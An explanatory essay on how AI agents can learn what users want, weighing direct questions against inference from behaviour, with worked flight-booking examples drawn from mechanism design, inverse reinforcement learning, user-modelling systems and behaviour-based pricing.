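# Asking People What They Want or Inferring It from Their Behaviour: Preference Elicitation for AI Agents

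## Acting for someone whose wishes are not fully known

Preference elicitation means learning what a person wants by asking them questions or offering them choices. The subject developed in economics and computer science, where researchers study how auctions, markets and matching schemes can gather the wishes of many people. It now also concerns AI agents, programs that book travel, buy goods or negotiate prices on someone's behalf. The person an agent acts for is its user (economists say "principal"). Instead of asking questions, an agent can also rely on a behavioural record, which is data on what the user did, such as clicks, purchases, screen activity or location, collected without asking about their wishes.

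An agent booking a flight might have to choose between two that differ only in price and travel time. If the direct flight costs $120 more and saves 12 hours, the right choice depends on whether the user values an hour at more than $10. A user who values an hour at $15 would get $180 worth of time for the extra $120 and be $60 better off, while one who values it at $6 would get only $72 worth and be $48 worse off.

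The agent has two ways to find out. It can read the user's past bookings, count three stopovers in four trips, and conclude that the user prefers to save money. Or it can ask, "Would you pay $120 to arrive 12 hours sooner?" Reading the bookings takes none of the user's attention, but it relies on a guess about why they booked as they did (perhaps an employer set the budget). Asking interrupts the user but addresses the missing fact directly. Either way, the agent only needs to know whether an hour is worth more or less than $10 to the user, not its exact value.

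### Preference, value and honest reporting

A preference is a ranking of options, such as a user preferring the direct flight at the current fares. Utility gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. When money changes hands, a convenient number is value minus price. The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), a popular account of that year's economics prize, explains this with the sale of a piano. If Peter values the piano at *y* and pays *p*, he gains *y* − *p*. If its owner, Erika, values it at *x*, she gains *p* − *x*. Their gains add up to *y* − *x* whatever the price. Measuring gain this way assumes that a dollar matters as much to someone after they pay as it did before, which is harmless for a difference in air fares but less so for the price of a house.

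These definitions assume that there is a ranking to find. For the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, preferences range over "lotteries over complete futures", meaning gambles whose outcomes are whole courses of events. By that standard, the flight question covers only a small part of what the user cares about, and "nothing else separates them" is a strong assumption. Saving twelve hours can matter more before a wedding than before an empty weekend. Kanwal and Tran, in *Constructive Alignment*, object to the idea of a fixed target. They argue that people construct preferences partly through interaction, including interaction with adaptive technology. A user who has never put a price on an hour may settle on a figure only when asked. The agent still needs a yes or a no, but the wording of its question may have helped form the answer.

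Elicitation uses queries, which are single questions put to a person or to software that answers on their behalf. When several parties with differing interests answer, the rules for using their answers matter as much as the questions. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what people report into an outcome and, often, payments. It is incentive compatible if each participant does best by reporting honestly.

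Sensible-looking rules can fail this test. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007), the economist Roger Myerson's Nobel lecture, gives a small example. A seller values an object at either $0 or $80, and a buyer values it at either $100 or $20. Each knows only their own value and thinks the other's two possible values are equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values, recommends a trade whenever the buyer's is higher, and sets the price halfway between them. Suppose the object is worth $0 to the seller and the buyer is honest. An honest seller gets $10 half the time and $50 half the time, an average of $30. A seller who claims $80 loses the sale to the $20 buyer but gets $90 from the $100 buyer, an average of $45. So the seller lies, and the halfway rule is not incentive compatible.

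Myerson's repair makes lying unprofitable by letting some good trades fail. When both sides are eager (a $0 seller and a $100 buyer), they trade at $50. When only one side is eager, they trade with probability 5/6, at a price that gives the eager side a $20 gain. The $0 seller now expects $33.33 whether he tells the truth or claims $80. As a result, one time in twelve, two people who would both have gained from a trade don't make one.

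### Why not ask for everything at once

The revelation principle seems to make the choice of questions unimportant. According to this theorem, whatever a mechanism achieves in equilibrium (a state in which nobody gains by changing only their own conduct), a designer can also achieve by asking everyone for their full preferences at once, with honesty as an equilibrium. Myerson's proof starts with people in a bargaining scheme who each follow their best strategy, which may include exaggerating. A trustworthy mediator asks for everyone's preferences in confidence, computes the messages that people with those preferences would have sent, and recommends what the original scheme would have led them to do. Nobody can gain by lying to the mediator, because they could then also have gained by changing their strategy in the original scheme, which was in equilibrium.

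The principle means that a theorist looking for the best possible mechanism need only search among those that ask people for all their relevant information and reward honesty, and can then translate the best of these into something more realistic. Even when the principle's assumptions hold, the Nobel Prize account notes, a mechanism may have several equilibria, and people may end up in a worse one than the designer intended.

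The principle falls short as a guide to what an agent should ask, for reasons that have little to do with lying. The economist Ilya Segal (2006) collects these reasons in a survey of the field, *Communication in Economic Mechanisms*, and argues that full disclosure would be enough if incentives were the only concern. But full reports can be too long, too laborious to work out and too risky to share. The first two problems remain even when everyone is honest.

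Describing preferences in full can take too long when options combine. A bidder who wants several objects would have to value every possible bundle, and the number of bundles grows exponentially with the number of objects. A trip with ten optional extras has 1,024 versions. Full descriptions can be wasteful even in tiny problems. Segal considers one object and two people, each of whom values it at 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the aim is to give it to whoever values it more. If both announce their values, they send four bits (yes-or-no signals), but two are enough. The first person says only "low" (0 or 1) or "high" (2 or 3). After "low", the second person lets the first have the object only if their own value is 0. After "high", the second person takes it only if their own value is 3. This gives the right result in every case without either person announcing an exact value.

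Working out the answers also takes effort. People do not already know what every option is worth to them, so to report the value of 1,024 trips, a user would have to think about each one. The effort depends on more than the length of the answer. Segal notes that someone may find it easier to say whether their value is above or below 1.5 than whether it is even or odd, although each answer takes one bit. An agent that counts only its questions can therefore misjudge how much it is asking of the user.

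Disclosure is risky because others can act on what they learn. Myerson's repaired mechanism, for example, gives the two traders a reason to be honest only if they report separately. If the $0 seller learns that the buyer has reported a value of $100, honesty brings the seller $50, while claiming $80 brings an expected $66.67. In the flight case, an agent that tells the airline its user would pay up to $180 for the time saved gives the airline a reason to charge $179 extra. Buying the direct ticket without disclosing that limit reveals only that the user would pay at least $120.

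### Behaviour as evidence, preferences as private information

Two research traditions deal differently with not knowing what people want. Russell represents the one that begins with behaviour. He criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people write down an objective and a machine optimises it. He argues that people rarely specify the objective completely and correctly, and that a capable machine will pursue the faulty version anyway. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* proposes three principles instead: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible; it is uncertain at first about what they are; and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

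Russell's third principle counts commands, requests, guidance and permissions as behaviour, along with choices and inaction. In his formal model, the assistance game, the robot's whole job is to serve a goal that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each goal the human might have and revises those probabilities as the two interact. Stating a preference is one of the moves open to the human. The game differs from inverse reinforcement learning, which computes the goals that would explain observed behaviour, because the human takes the robot into account when acting and may deliberately teach it.

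The best argument for inference is that people constantly infer what others want, and do it well. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell describes watching someone press buttons at a cash machine. An onlooker sees a person getting money out rather than a sequence of arm movements. The onlooker may be wrong, since the person could be a thief or an actor, but a second look or a glimpse of a camera usually settles the question. Russell expects machines to build a general picture of human wants from sources such as books, then refine it for each individual as they learn, say, that this person is a vegan. An agent with such a picture would never need to ask whether its user likes to arrive with their luggage, and people would not use an agent that had to ask about everything.

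Economists came to the problem through a dispute over central planning. In 1945 Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among individuals, and that economic institutions are above all ways of communicating it. Leonid Hurwicz formalised this idea in 1960, defining a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a rule assigns an outcome to them. In 1972 he asked why anyone would send truthful messages. In this tradition, a preference is private information that people disclose when it benefits them and otherwise distort or withhold, as the $0 seller did.

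Michael Jordan, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley and Inria, restates the point for AI in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (2025). He separates two kinds of uncertainty. One comes from sampling, because the data cover only part of what would be useful, and more data help. The other comes from information asymmetry, where one party knows something and may have strategic reasons to conceal it. This second kind does not tend to shrink as the sample grows. It calls for an economic mechanism, and Jordan's example is a menu. A seller who cannot tell which customers would pay more offers several combinations of service and price, and customers choose among them using what they alone know. The two air fares are such a menu.

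How far Jordan's argument applies depends on whom the user is dealing with. Russell observes that a robot built on his principles, unlike a human employee, has no interests of its own. A user therefore has no motive to hide from such an agent how much an hour is worth to them. The remaining problem is mostly that the agent doesn't know, and it can learn from the user's bookings, or faster by asking. Jordan's argument applies in full between the agent and the airline. Many real agents will fall between these two cases, because the companies that run them have other customers. Jordan describes a platform that serves its users for a fee and then sells their data to outside buyers. The users lose control of their information and get no new service in return, and he expects them to leave unless the platform guarantees some privacy. Users of an agent run this way have reason to be careful about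 what they tell it.

### From surveillance to interaction

"Surveillance" and "interaction" are the ends of a range defined by how far the person acts in order to inform the agent. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, by the robotics researchers Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), distinguishes information that people purposefully communicate from information that they leak. Examples of leaked information include a person's hand pushing a robot away, and even a row of shoes by the door, which someone must have lined up.

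Most of what agents learn from lies between the extremes. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025), a survey, counts as implicit any feedback that an agent infers by observing the user's actions, and treats ratings, corrections and guidance as separate types. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a rating as a score for one item, for instance from 1 to 10, and a comparison as a judgement between items. Researchers favour comparisons on the assumption that people find them easier than absolute scores. The flight case has an instance of each:

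| Evidence | In the flight case | Does the user mean to inform the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural record | The user took a stopover on three of four past trips | No |
| Correction | The user cancels the stopover the agent booked and takes the direct flight | Partly; the main aim is to fix the trip |
| Rating | The user gives the agent's booking 3 out of 10 | Yes |
| Posed choice | The agent shows both flights and the user picks one | Yes |
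| Instruction or answer | "On this trip, time matters more than money" | Yes |

The range does not match the economists' distinction between stated preference (what people say they want) and revealed preference (what their choices imply). When someone is asked to choose between options, their choice reveals a preference and also answers a question. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), for example, people wrote instructions for an AI agent and also revealed their preferences by choosing between pairs of lotteries presented by the experimenters.

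Jeon and colleagues bring the whole range under one formula. They treat every piece of behaviour as a choice from a set of options, and assume that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is how good the option is for the person and $\beta$ is how reliably the person picks the better one. If an hour is worth $v$ dollars to the user, the direct flight is better by $12v - 120$, and so

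$$P(\text{direct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(12v - 120)}}.$$

Suppose the agent thinks $v$ is either 15 or 6, with equal probability, and sets $\beta$ at 0.02 per dollar. A user with $v = 15$ picks the direct flight about 77% of the time, and one with $v = 6$ about 28% of the time. After seeing the user pick the direct flight, the agent raises its probability that $v = 15$ from 50% to about 74%.

The calculation is the same whether the choice comes from last year's bookings or from a question the agent asked a minute ago, but the agent needs to know which options the user had. It knows them when it asked the question itself, but has to guess them for a past booking, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. If only the direct flight was still available when the user booked last year, both kinds of user would have bought it, and the probability should have stayed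 at 50%.

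## Checking what records of behaviour can show

Even if an agent knows exactly which flights its user saw last year, it can't tell what the user wanted unless it also knows how they chose. Suppose two users each chose a cheap flight with a stopover over a direct flight that was 12 hours shorter. One may value an hour at $5, while the other may value it at $20 but have sorted the list by price without noticing how long the trip took. Their booking histories are identical, but the agent should book the stopover for the first user and the direct flight for the second.

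### From bookings to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard formal treatment of this problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function, which is a rule that scores what happens, and searches for the behaviour with the highest total score. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked in the other direction, from observed behaviour to the reward. In outline, the method goes like this:

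1. Describe the person's situation as a set of states (such as "two flights on the screen") and actions (such as "buy the cheap one"), with the probability that each action leads to each later state.
2. Propose a reward function, for instance "minus the fare, and minus $5 for every hour of travel".
3. Work out how someone with that reward would behave, using an assumption about how people choose.
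4. Compare the result with the record, and keep, drop or reweight the proposal.

The simplest assumption for step 3 is that the person always acts optimally. Ng and Russell derived an exact test for this case, which Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate. Let $R$ list the reward of each state, and let $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, say how much the person discounts later rewards. The matrix $P_\pi$ holds the probabilities of moving between states when the person behaves as observed, and $P_a$ holds the probabilities if they take action $a$ instead. The observed behaviour is optimal for $R$ exactly when, for every action $a$,

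$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

The term $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the total discounted reward the person can expect from each state if they carry on as observed. The inequality means that no single departure from their usual behaviour would make them better off. For the cheap flight, it means that 12 hours are worth at most $120 to the user, or $10 an hour.

People slip, though, and under strict optimality a single slip can rule out the true reward. Researchers therefore often assume that people are noisily rational, which is the assumption behind the formula that Jeon and colleagues use. When choices follow one another, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ becomes

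$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta A(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta A(s,a')}},$$

where $A(s,a)$ is the value of taking $a$ relative to the best available action, assuming good choices afterwards. As before, $\beta$ is how reliably the person picks the better option; at zero they choose at random.

With $\beta$ at 0.02 per dollar, a user who values an hour at $5 gains $60 by taking the cheap flight and does so about 77% of the time. A user who values an hour at $20 loses $120 by taking it and does so about 8% of the time. If an agent starts out considering the two values equally likely, one cheap booking should raise its probability for $5 to about 90%. If $\beta$ were ten times smaller, the same booking would raise it only to 55%, so the agent's confidence depends heavily on $\beta$, which cannot be read from the booking.

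### Rewards that explain everything

If every state has a reward of zero, no action is better than any other, so any behaviour is optimal. In the test above, setting $R$ to zero gives $0 \ge 0$. More generally, many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy. They suggested picking the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible way to choose, but it reflects the researcher's preference for wide margins rather than anything in the record.

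Amin and Singh separate the harmless part of this ambiguity from the part that matters. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, like switching from dollars to cents, or adding the same amount to each does not change what a person would do in any situation. A reward of zero everywhere is also consistent with any behaviour, but an agent can exclude it by assuming that its user wants something. The ambiguity matters when different rewards imply the same choice in the observed situation but different choices in others. If a perfectly rational user books a cheap flight, that choice is consistent with valuing their time at either $1 or $9 an hour, but these values call for different flights when the direct one costs only $60 more.

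### Separating wishes from mistakes

So far the agent has assumed a model of how people choose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines the case where the agent must infer that model too. The paper describes a person by a reward and a planner. The planner is the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour, and it includes the person's biases and oversights. The agent observes only the behaviour that the two produce together.

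Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the agent knows this behaviour perfectly, so further observation could not help, and prove that every possible reward still fits it. The proof is almost trivial, because any reward can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. The flight case has a less artificial example. A user who always sorts by price and takes the top result will make the same choice at every fare as an attentive user who puts no value on time.

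The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that some absurd explanations do very well:

- The user wants nothing and would behave this way regardless.
- The user's only wish is to do, at each moment, exactly what they do, and they carry it out perfectly.
- The user wishes to do anything except what they do, and always picks the worst option.

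A few extra lines of code can turn a description of the behaviour into any of these absurd explanations. No explanation can be much shorter than that description, because running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour. The absurd explanations are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. Simplicity also does not distinguish a sensible explanation from one in which the user wants the opposite of everything they seem to want and is correspondingly bad at getting it.

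A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The claim that realistic explanations are longer is a conjecture that they support with examples, and any comparison of length depends on choosing a reasonable programming language. The proof that every reward fits the behaviour doesn't depend on the conjecture or the choice of language.

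The theorem applies to an agent that makes no assumptions about how wishes lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann note, however, that people constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and that these judgements often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation, which they call normative assumptions. An agent could use such assumptions too, but its picture of the user would then depend partly on whoever chose them.

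### What different data leave open

Once the agent has a fixed model of how people choose, we can work out exactly what it can learn from a given type of data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) group together rewards that no amount of that data could tell apart, then ask whether the differences within a group matter for the task. If the same flight is best under every reward that fits the bookings, the agent can book it without knowing which reward is the true one.

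| Data, in unlimited supply | What the agent still cannot determine |
|---|---|
| Actions of a perfectly rational person | Anything beyond which actions are best in each situation |
| Actions of a noisily rational person, with $\beta$ known | How reward divides between earlier and later steps, or between the possible outcomes of one action |
| Error-free comparisons of stretches of behaviour | The scale of the rewards, and in some settings everything except their ranking and which of them are zero |
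| Noisily rational comparisons of stretches of behaviour, with $\beta$ known | Only the reward for events that cannot happen |

Noisy comparisons reveal more about a user's preferences than error-free ones, because the noise model links how often the user errs to the size of the difference between the options. If a user never errs and chooses the cheap flight, the agent learns only that an hour is worth less than $10. If a noisily rational user with $\beta = 0.02$ chooses it 77% of the time over many identical trips, the agent can infer that the difference is $60 and an hour is worth $5. Skalse and colleagues warn that this result depends on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data, and that real people rarely fit the formula perfectly.

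Most of these ambiguities are harmless if the agent only has to choose well in the situation where the data came from. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because they reveal only a ranking, which is not enough when outcomes are uncertain. The other ambiguities can lead to wrong choices when circumstances change. Suppose a connection fails one time in ten. Ana dislikes any stopover by $60, however it turns out. Ben dislikes a smooth one by $40 and a missed connection by $240, which also averages $60. Both take the stopover when it saves $80, and their choices match at any other saving too. In winter, when the connection fails three times in ten, Ben's average cost rises to $100, so at the same $80 saving he should fly direct and Ana should still take the stopover.

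Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. For a broad class of data, including the actions of noisily rational people, the record may leave a reward completely unconstrained wherever the new situation works differently from the old one. The result assumes that rewards can depend on how an action turns out, as Ben's do.

### What narrows the possibilities

Observing the same person in different situations removes some of this ambiguity. Amin and Singh show that an observer who can choose the situations freely can recover a rational person's reward from only a few of them, apart from the harmless changes of scale. With flights, the observer could vary the fares. If the direct flight costs $120 extra, the user's choice shows whether an hour is worth more or less than $10 to them. If they take the cheaper flight, the observer can next set the difference at $60 to test whether an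 hour is worth more or less than $5. Four such choices narrow the possible value of an hour from a $20 range to a $1.25 range. When the observer can only pick from a fixed list of situations, Amin and Singh find that choosing the most informative one each time works nearly as well as the best possible plan.

Similar results hold for people who make mistakes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, under a noisy model of choice, an observer can recover the reward, apart from a constant, by seeing the person in two sufficiently different environments. For example, suppose a user takes the cheap flight 77% of the time when it saves $120, and 65% when it saves $90. The observer can calculate from the change in frequency that $\beta$ is 0.02, and from the two frequencies together that the user values an hour at $5.

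These results may not fully apply to an agent reading old bookings. The agent did not choose the fares, so it may have no trips that test the value it needs to estimate. (An agent that could set the fares to find out would in effect be asking questions.) The results also assume that the person takes everything relevant into account, at least noisily. If a user never looks at travel time, new fares will not reveal that.

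The agent needs a better assumption about rationality, and a bad assumption does more harm as the amount of data grows. Suppose a user has taken the cheap flight on ten identical trips. An agent that assumes noisy rationality with $\beta$ at 0.02 will now favour $5 over $20 by more than four billion to one. An agent that allows a 50% chance that the user always ignores travel time would put the probability of $5 at 63% after one booking. From the next nine, it would learn mainly about how the user shops. It would become 92% sure that the user ignores travel time, and its probability for $5 would fall to 54%.

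The agent could do better with a narrower assumption, such as that people consider travel time when a site displays it next to the price. It might then give more weight to bookings from such sites. Armstrong and Mindermann also point to earlier work that infers specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, together with preferences. These methods can succeed when the person's biases are the kind the designer anticipated.

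Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning changes the situation by letting the person know that a machine is learning from them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out this formal basis of Russell's assistance game. The human and the robot receive the same payoff, so the human can benefit from taking an action that is slightly worse in itself but tells the robot more about what the human wants.

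Suppose a direct flight saves 12 hours and costs $250 more than one with a stopover. A user who values an hour at $20 would gain $240 worth of time from the direct flight, so they would normally take the stopover. But if they know that the agent is learning from their choices, they might buy the direct flight anyway, losing $10 now to avoid a series of unwanted stopovers later. An agent that expects this will interpret the purchase as an attempt to teach it, while one that treats it as an ordinary purchase will wrongly conclude that the user values an hour at $20.83 or more.

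*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve such games, which also works without assuming that the human is perfectly rational. In the solutions to the paper's larger games, the human teaches, and the robot obtains more for the human by interpreting the actions as teaching. The agent still needs a good model of how its user teaches. It also cannot apply this method to bookings the user made before the agent existed, because the user did not mean them as lessons. People who know that software is tracking them may also change their behaviour for reasons unrelated to teaching it.

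### When more use means less satisfaction

Media platforms face a version of this problem whenever they treat time spent as a sign of what users want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that wants to make its users as well off as possible but sees only their engagement, meaning how much they use it. The users have inconsistent preferences, in that what they choose in the moment can differ from what they actually want.

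In this model, people can have long sessions that are worth very little to them. A series of changes can also steadily increase engagement until users suddenly quit, and a platform that relied on engagement figures would think the changes were succeeding until then. Whether an increase in engagement is good for users depends on how the content has changed. Some changes increase use by making the platform better for people, while others increase use but leave people worse off. Total time spent rises in both cases, so the platform cannot tell from it which has happened.

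The same applies to a travel agent program that learns from browsing. If a user scrolls through holiday deals for an hour every night, they may be planning a trip, or they may be putting off sleep and wish they would stop. A program that assumed noisy rationality would infer that the deals are worth an hour a night to them. More nights of data would increase the program's confidence in this inference without making it more likely to be true.

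### Learning about a user from their screen

Recent systems use far richer records than clicks or bookings. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes screenshots as a person types and clicks, which an AI model that can read images then transcribes. A language model uses the transcripts to write short statements about the person, each with a confidence from 1 to 10 and an estimate of how quickly it will go out of date. When new evidence arrives, the system finds related statements and revises them. For example, "views ice cream recipes while writing" became "is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" after the user sent some to a colleague during a meeting.

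The system relies on the language model's assumptions about how people's actions relate to their wishes, without computing a reward or specifying a planner. The model presumably learned these assumptions from the human writing in its training data. They may include many of the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann think people rely on, but nobody has written them down or can easily check them.

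Shaikh and colleagues first tested the system on email. Eighteen people gave it their last 200 messages and judged 76% of a sample of its statements correct, including all those with the highest confidence. Five people then let it observe their screens for five days and judged 79% of the sampled statements correct. Many of these were plain facts, such as a person's field of research. From one participant's emails about food deliveries, the system inferred that they valued convenience and would pay for it. This is close to what a flight-booking agent needs, but the agent would still have to find out whether that person would pay $120 to save 12 hours.

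The confidence scores were less reliable on screen data than on email. Shaikh and colleagues measured them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The system scored 0.17 on email and 0.28 on screen activity, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every statement a probability of 50%. Shaikh and colleagues attribute the errors to underconfidence, which is safer than overconfidence, but an agent could not use such scores without adjustment to decide when to act and when to ask. One participant suggested that the system should check its low-confidence guesses with the user.

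The system stores its statements on the user's computer, with the reasoning and observations behind each one, and the user can edit or delete them. It keeps statements it no longer treats as true but leaves them out of normal searches. In the studies, the AI models ran on servers the researchers controlled. A filter is meant to block anything the user would not expect the system to record, such as a banking password. Even so, participants in the email study flagged 7 of 180 statements as violating their privacy. One person flagged three of these and traced the problem to a phishing email. The system had treated the email as a sign of that person's interests, although an inbox also contains what other people chose to send.

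Four systems from 2026 take the idea further. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) presents LongNAP, which is trained to predict what a phone user will do next. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents Dawn, which looks for the motives that connect a person's activities. Tempo, from *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026), infers long-term goals and lets the user edit them. The newest is Coco, a desktop assistant from November that learns when its user would welcome help. Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) built it partly on the general user model and describe it in *Deep Personalization*.

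| System | Test | Result | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongNAP (Shaikh and colleagues) | 20 people, one month | 17.1% of predicted sequences scored at least 0.5 out of 1 for similarity to what happened | Past observations and its own reasoning about them |
| Dawn (Zhao and colleagues) | 9 people, at least four days | Average accuracy rating of 1.30 on a scale from −3 to 3 (general user model: 1.72) | Inferred motives, linked to the supporting observations |
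| Tempo (Sapkota and colleagues) | 14 people, one week | Average accuracy rating of 1.25 on the same scale | A hierarchy running from single screen actions up to life goals |
| Coco (Shao and colleagues) | 10 people, one week | F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515 | Written notes on activity and statements about the user, on the user's own machine |

LongNAP's score is better than it may look, because a person could do thousands of different things next and the model beat the strongest alternative by 39%. But predicting an action doesn't show whether the person wants to take it. In one of Shaikh and colleagues' examples, someone snoozes their alarm three times and the model predicts a fourth. That prediction may well be right, but an assistant that acted on it by silencing the alarm could make its user miss a flight.

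Dawn is designed to close this gap by looking for the reasons behind people's behaviour. Participants found its statements much more revealing than those of the general user model, with an average depth rating of 1.17 against −0.37. In a separate test, 12 people thought its proposed actions served their underlying needs better than those of an agent that had information only about the task, and were just as useful in the moment. Its mistakes show the limits of behaviour as evidence. It identified that one participant's cooking with friends competed with his research and treated this as a problem. He agreed that the two competed but did not think anything was wrong. Another participant found that several statements described her badly because the system had observed her only during spring break.

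Coco provides the best evidence that an agent can learn things from behaviour that a description leaves out. Shao and colleagues had an AI model play four types of user, such as one who wants as much automation as possible and one who prefers to learn by doing. They compared a version of Coco that had adapted to each user's reactions with an unadapted model that had the description used to create that user. The adapted version was better at predicting when users would welcome help. Using one model, it reached an F1 score of 0.48, against 0.39 for the unadapted model. F1 combines the share of offers that users want with the share of needs that the system notices, and a perfect score is 1. These users were simulated, but it is plausible that real people also cannot describe in a short profile when they like to be interrupted.

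In the study with real people, Coco learned from direct feedback as well as passive observation. Participants rated its suggestions with thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons and asked for help when it had not offered any. The study used the same signals to score Coco, so the score probably misses times when people wanted help but did not ask. Coco also searches its notes for signs of missed needs, such as someone repeating the same operation. Shao and colleagues describe these as possible opportunities rather than confirmed preferences, and expect the user's later reactions to correct them.

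Tempo involves the user more openly, asking twelve questions about things like their roles, routines and sources of stress before it observes anything. To explain why, Sapkota and colleagues give the example of someone researching schools and housing costs in another city, who could be building a stable home for a growing family or leaving a place where they no longer belong. More data or better models cannot always settle which, so Tempo shows the user its interpretation and treats any correction as a constraint on what it infers next.

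## Allowing for people who know they are watched

If users can see what an assistant has inferred about them, as Tempo's users can, they can also work out which actions led to the inference and act differently next time. Their behaviour then becomes partly a report, which they can distort like any other. Suppose an airline charges more to customers who have paid for direct flights before. A user who values an hour at $15 might book a stopover they would rather avoid, to keep later fares down. An agent would infer from that booking that they value an hour at less than $10.

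According to *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023), developers commonly assume that a person's reaction to a recommendation depends on the recommendation and not on the algorithm that produced it. Most of the methods for inferring rewards need a similar assumption. For example, observing a user at several different fares no longer determines their preferences if each fare they accept may raise the next one.

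### A seller who remembers its customers

Suppose a seller offers the same good in two periods, and each buyer wants one unit in each period. Half the buyers value a unit at $10 and half at $4. Supplying the good costs nothing, nobody discounts the future, and the seller cannot commit in advance to its second-period prices.

Without tracking, the seller earns most by charging $10 in both periods and selling only to the high-value half. That brings in ½ × $20 = $10 per buyer, averaged over everyone in the market. Charging $4 in both periods would sell to everybody but bring in only $8 per buyer.

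Now suppose the seller can recognise returning customers and the buyers do not suspect it. The seller charges everyone $10 in the first period. In the second period, it charges $10 to those who bought and $4 to those who did not. High-value buyers pay $20 in total and low-value buyers pay $4, so the seller earns an average of ½ × $20 + ½ × $4 = $12 per buyer. The seller can also tell from the purchase record exactly which buyers are high-value and which are low-value.

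Buyers who foresee all this behave differently. A high-value buyer who buys in the first period will pay $10 in the second and gain nothing from that purchase. One who holds back will look like a low-value buyer, pay $4 later and gain $6. Buying at once is therefore worthwhile only if it also brings a gain of $6, which means a first price of $4 or less. If the high-value buyers pay $4 and then $10, and the others wait and pay $4, the seller earns ½ × $4 + ½ × $10 + ½ × $4 = $9. (Low-value buyers gain nothing from buying at $4 in either period. If they buy at once too, the seller makes $4 from everyone and then $10 from half of them, which is again $9.)

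The seller earns less with a higher first price. Suppose it is $7. If every high-value buyer refused, the seller would learn nothing from refusals and keep the price at $10, so those buyers would gain nothing by holding out. In equilibrium, a third of them accept, and the seller's next offer to those who refused is $4 half the time and $10 otherwise. High-value buyers do equally well on average either way, because accepting gains them a sure $3 and refusing gives them an even chance of gaining $6. The seller earns only about $6.17 per buyer. Refusals are also a poor guide to what people want, since two in five people who turn down $7 value the good at $10.

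Economists call the penalty for revealing a high value the ratchet effect. In their survey *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination and Customer Recognition*, Fudenberg and Villas-Boas (2005) show that the effect also lowers profits when buyers' values vary continuously. If buyers believed a promise to ignore the record, the seller would do better to make one, because it could then go back to earning $10.

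Acquisti and Varian (2001), in *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History*, reach a similar conclusion for a seller who can announce all its prices in advance, including how they will depend on past purchases. The best plan that treats the two groups differently sells one unit to low-value buyers for $4 and two units to high-value buyers for $14. It cannot charge the high-value buyers more, because they could gain $6 by imitating the others. If a share $\pi$ of buyers have the high value $v_H$ and the rest have the low value $v_L$, this plan earns

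$$\pi v_H + v_L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(2\pi v_H + 2v_L\right).$$

The terms in the brackets are what the seller would earn by always charging the high price or always charging the low one. The plan earns their average, here $9, so it can never earn more than the better of the two.

Tracking does raise the seller's earnings if enough buyers are unsuspecting. Acquisti and Varian let a share $m$ of each group ignore the future. In the example, the unsuspecting high-value buyers pay $20 each and everyone else waits and pays $4, so the seller earns $4 + 8m$ dollars per buyer. That exceeds $10 only if more than three-quarters of buyers are unsuspecting. Some of these buyers may understand the tracking but find it too much trouble to delete cookies or pay anonymously.

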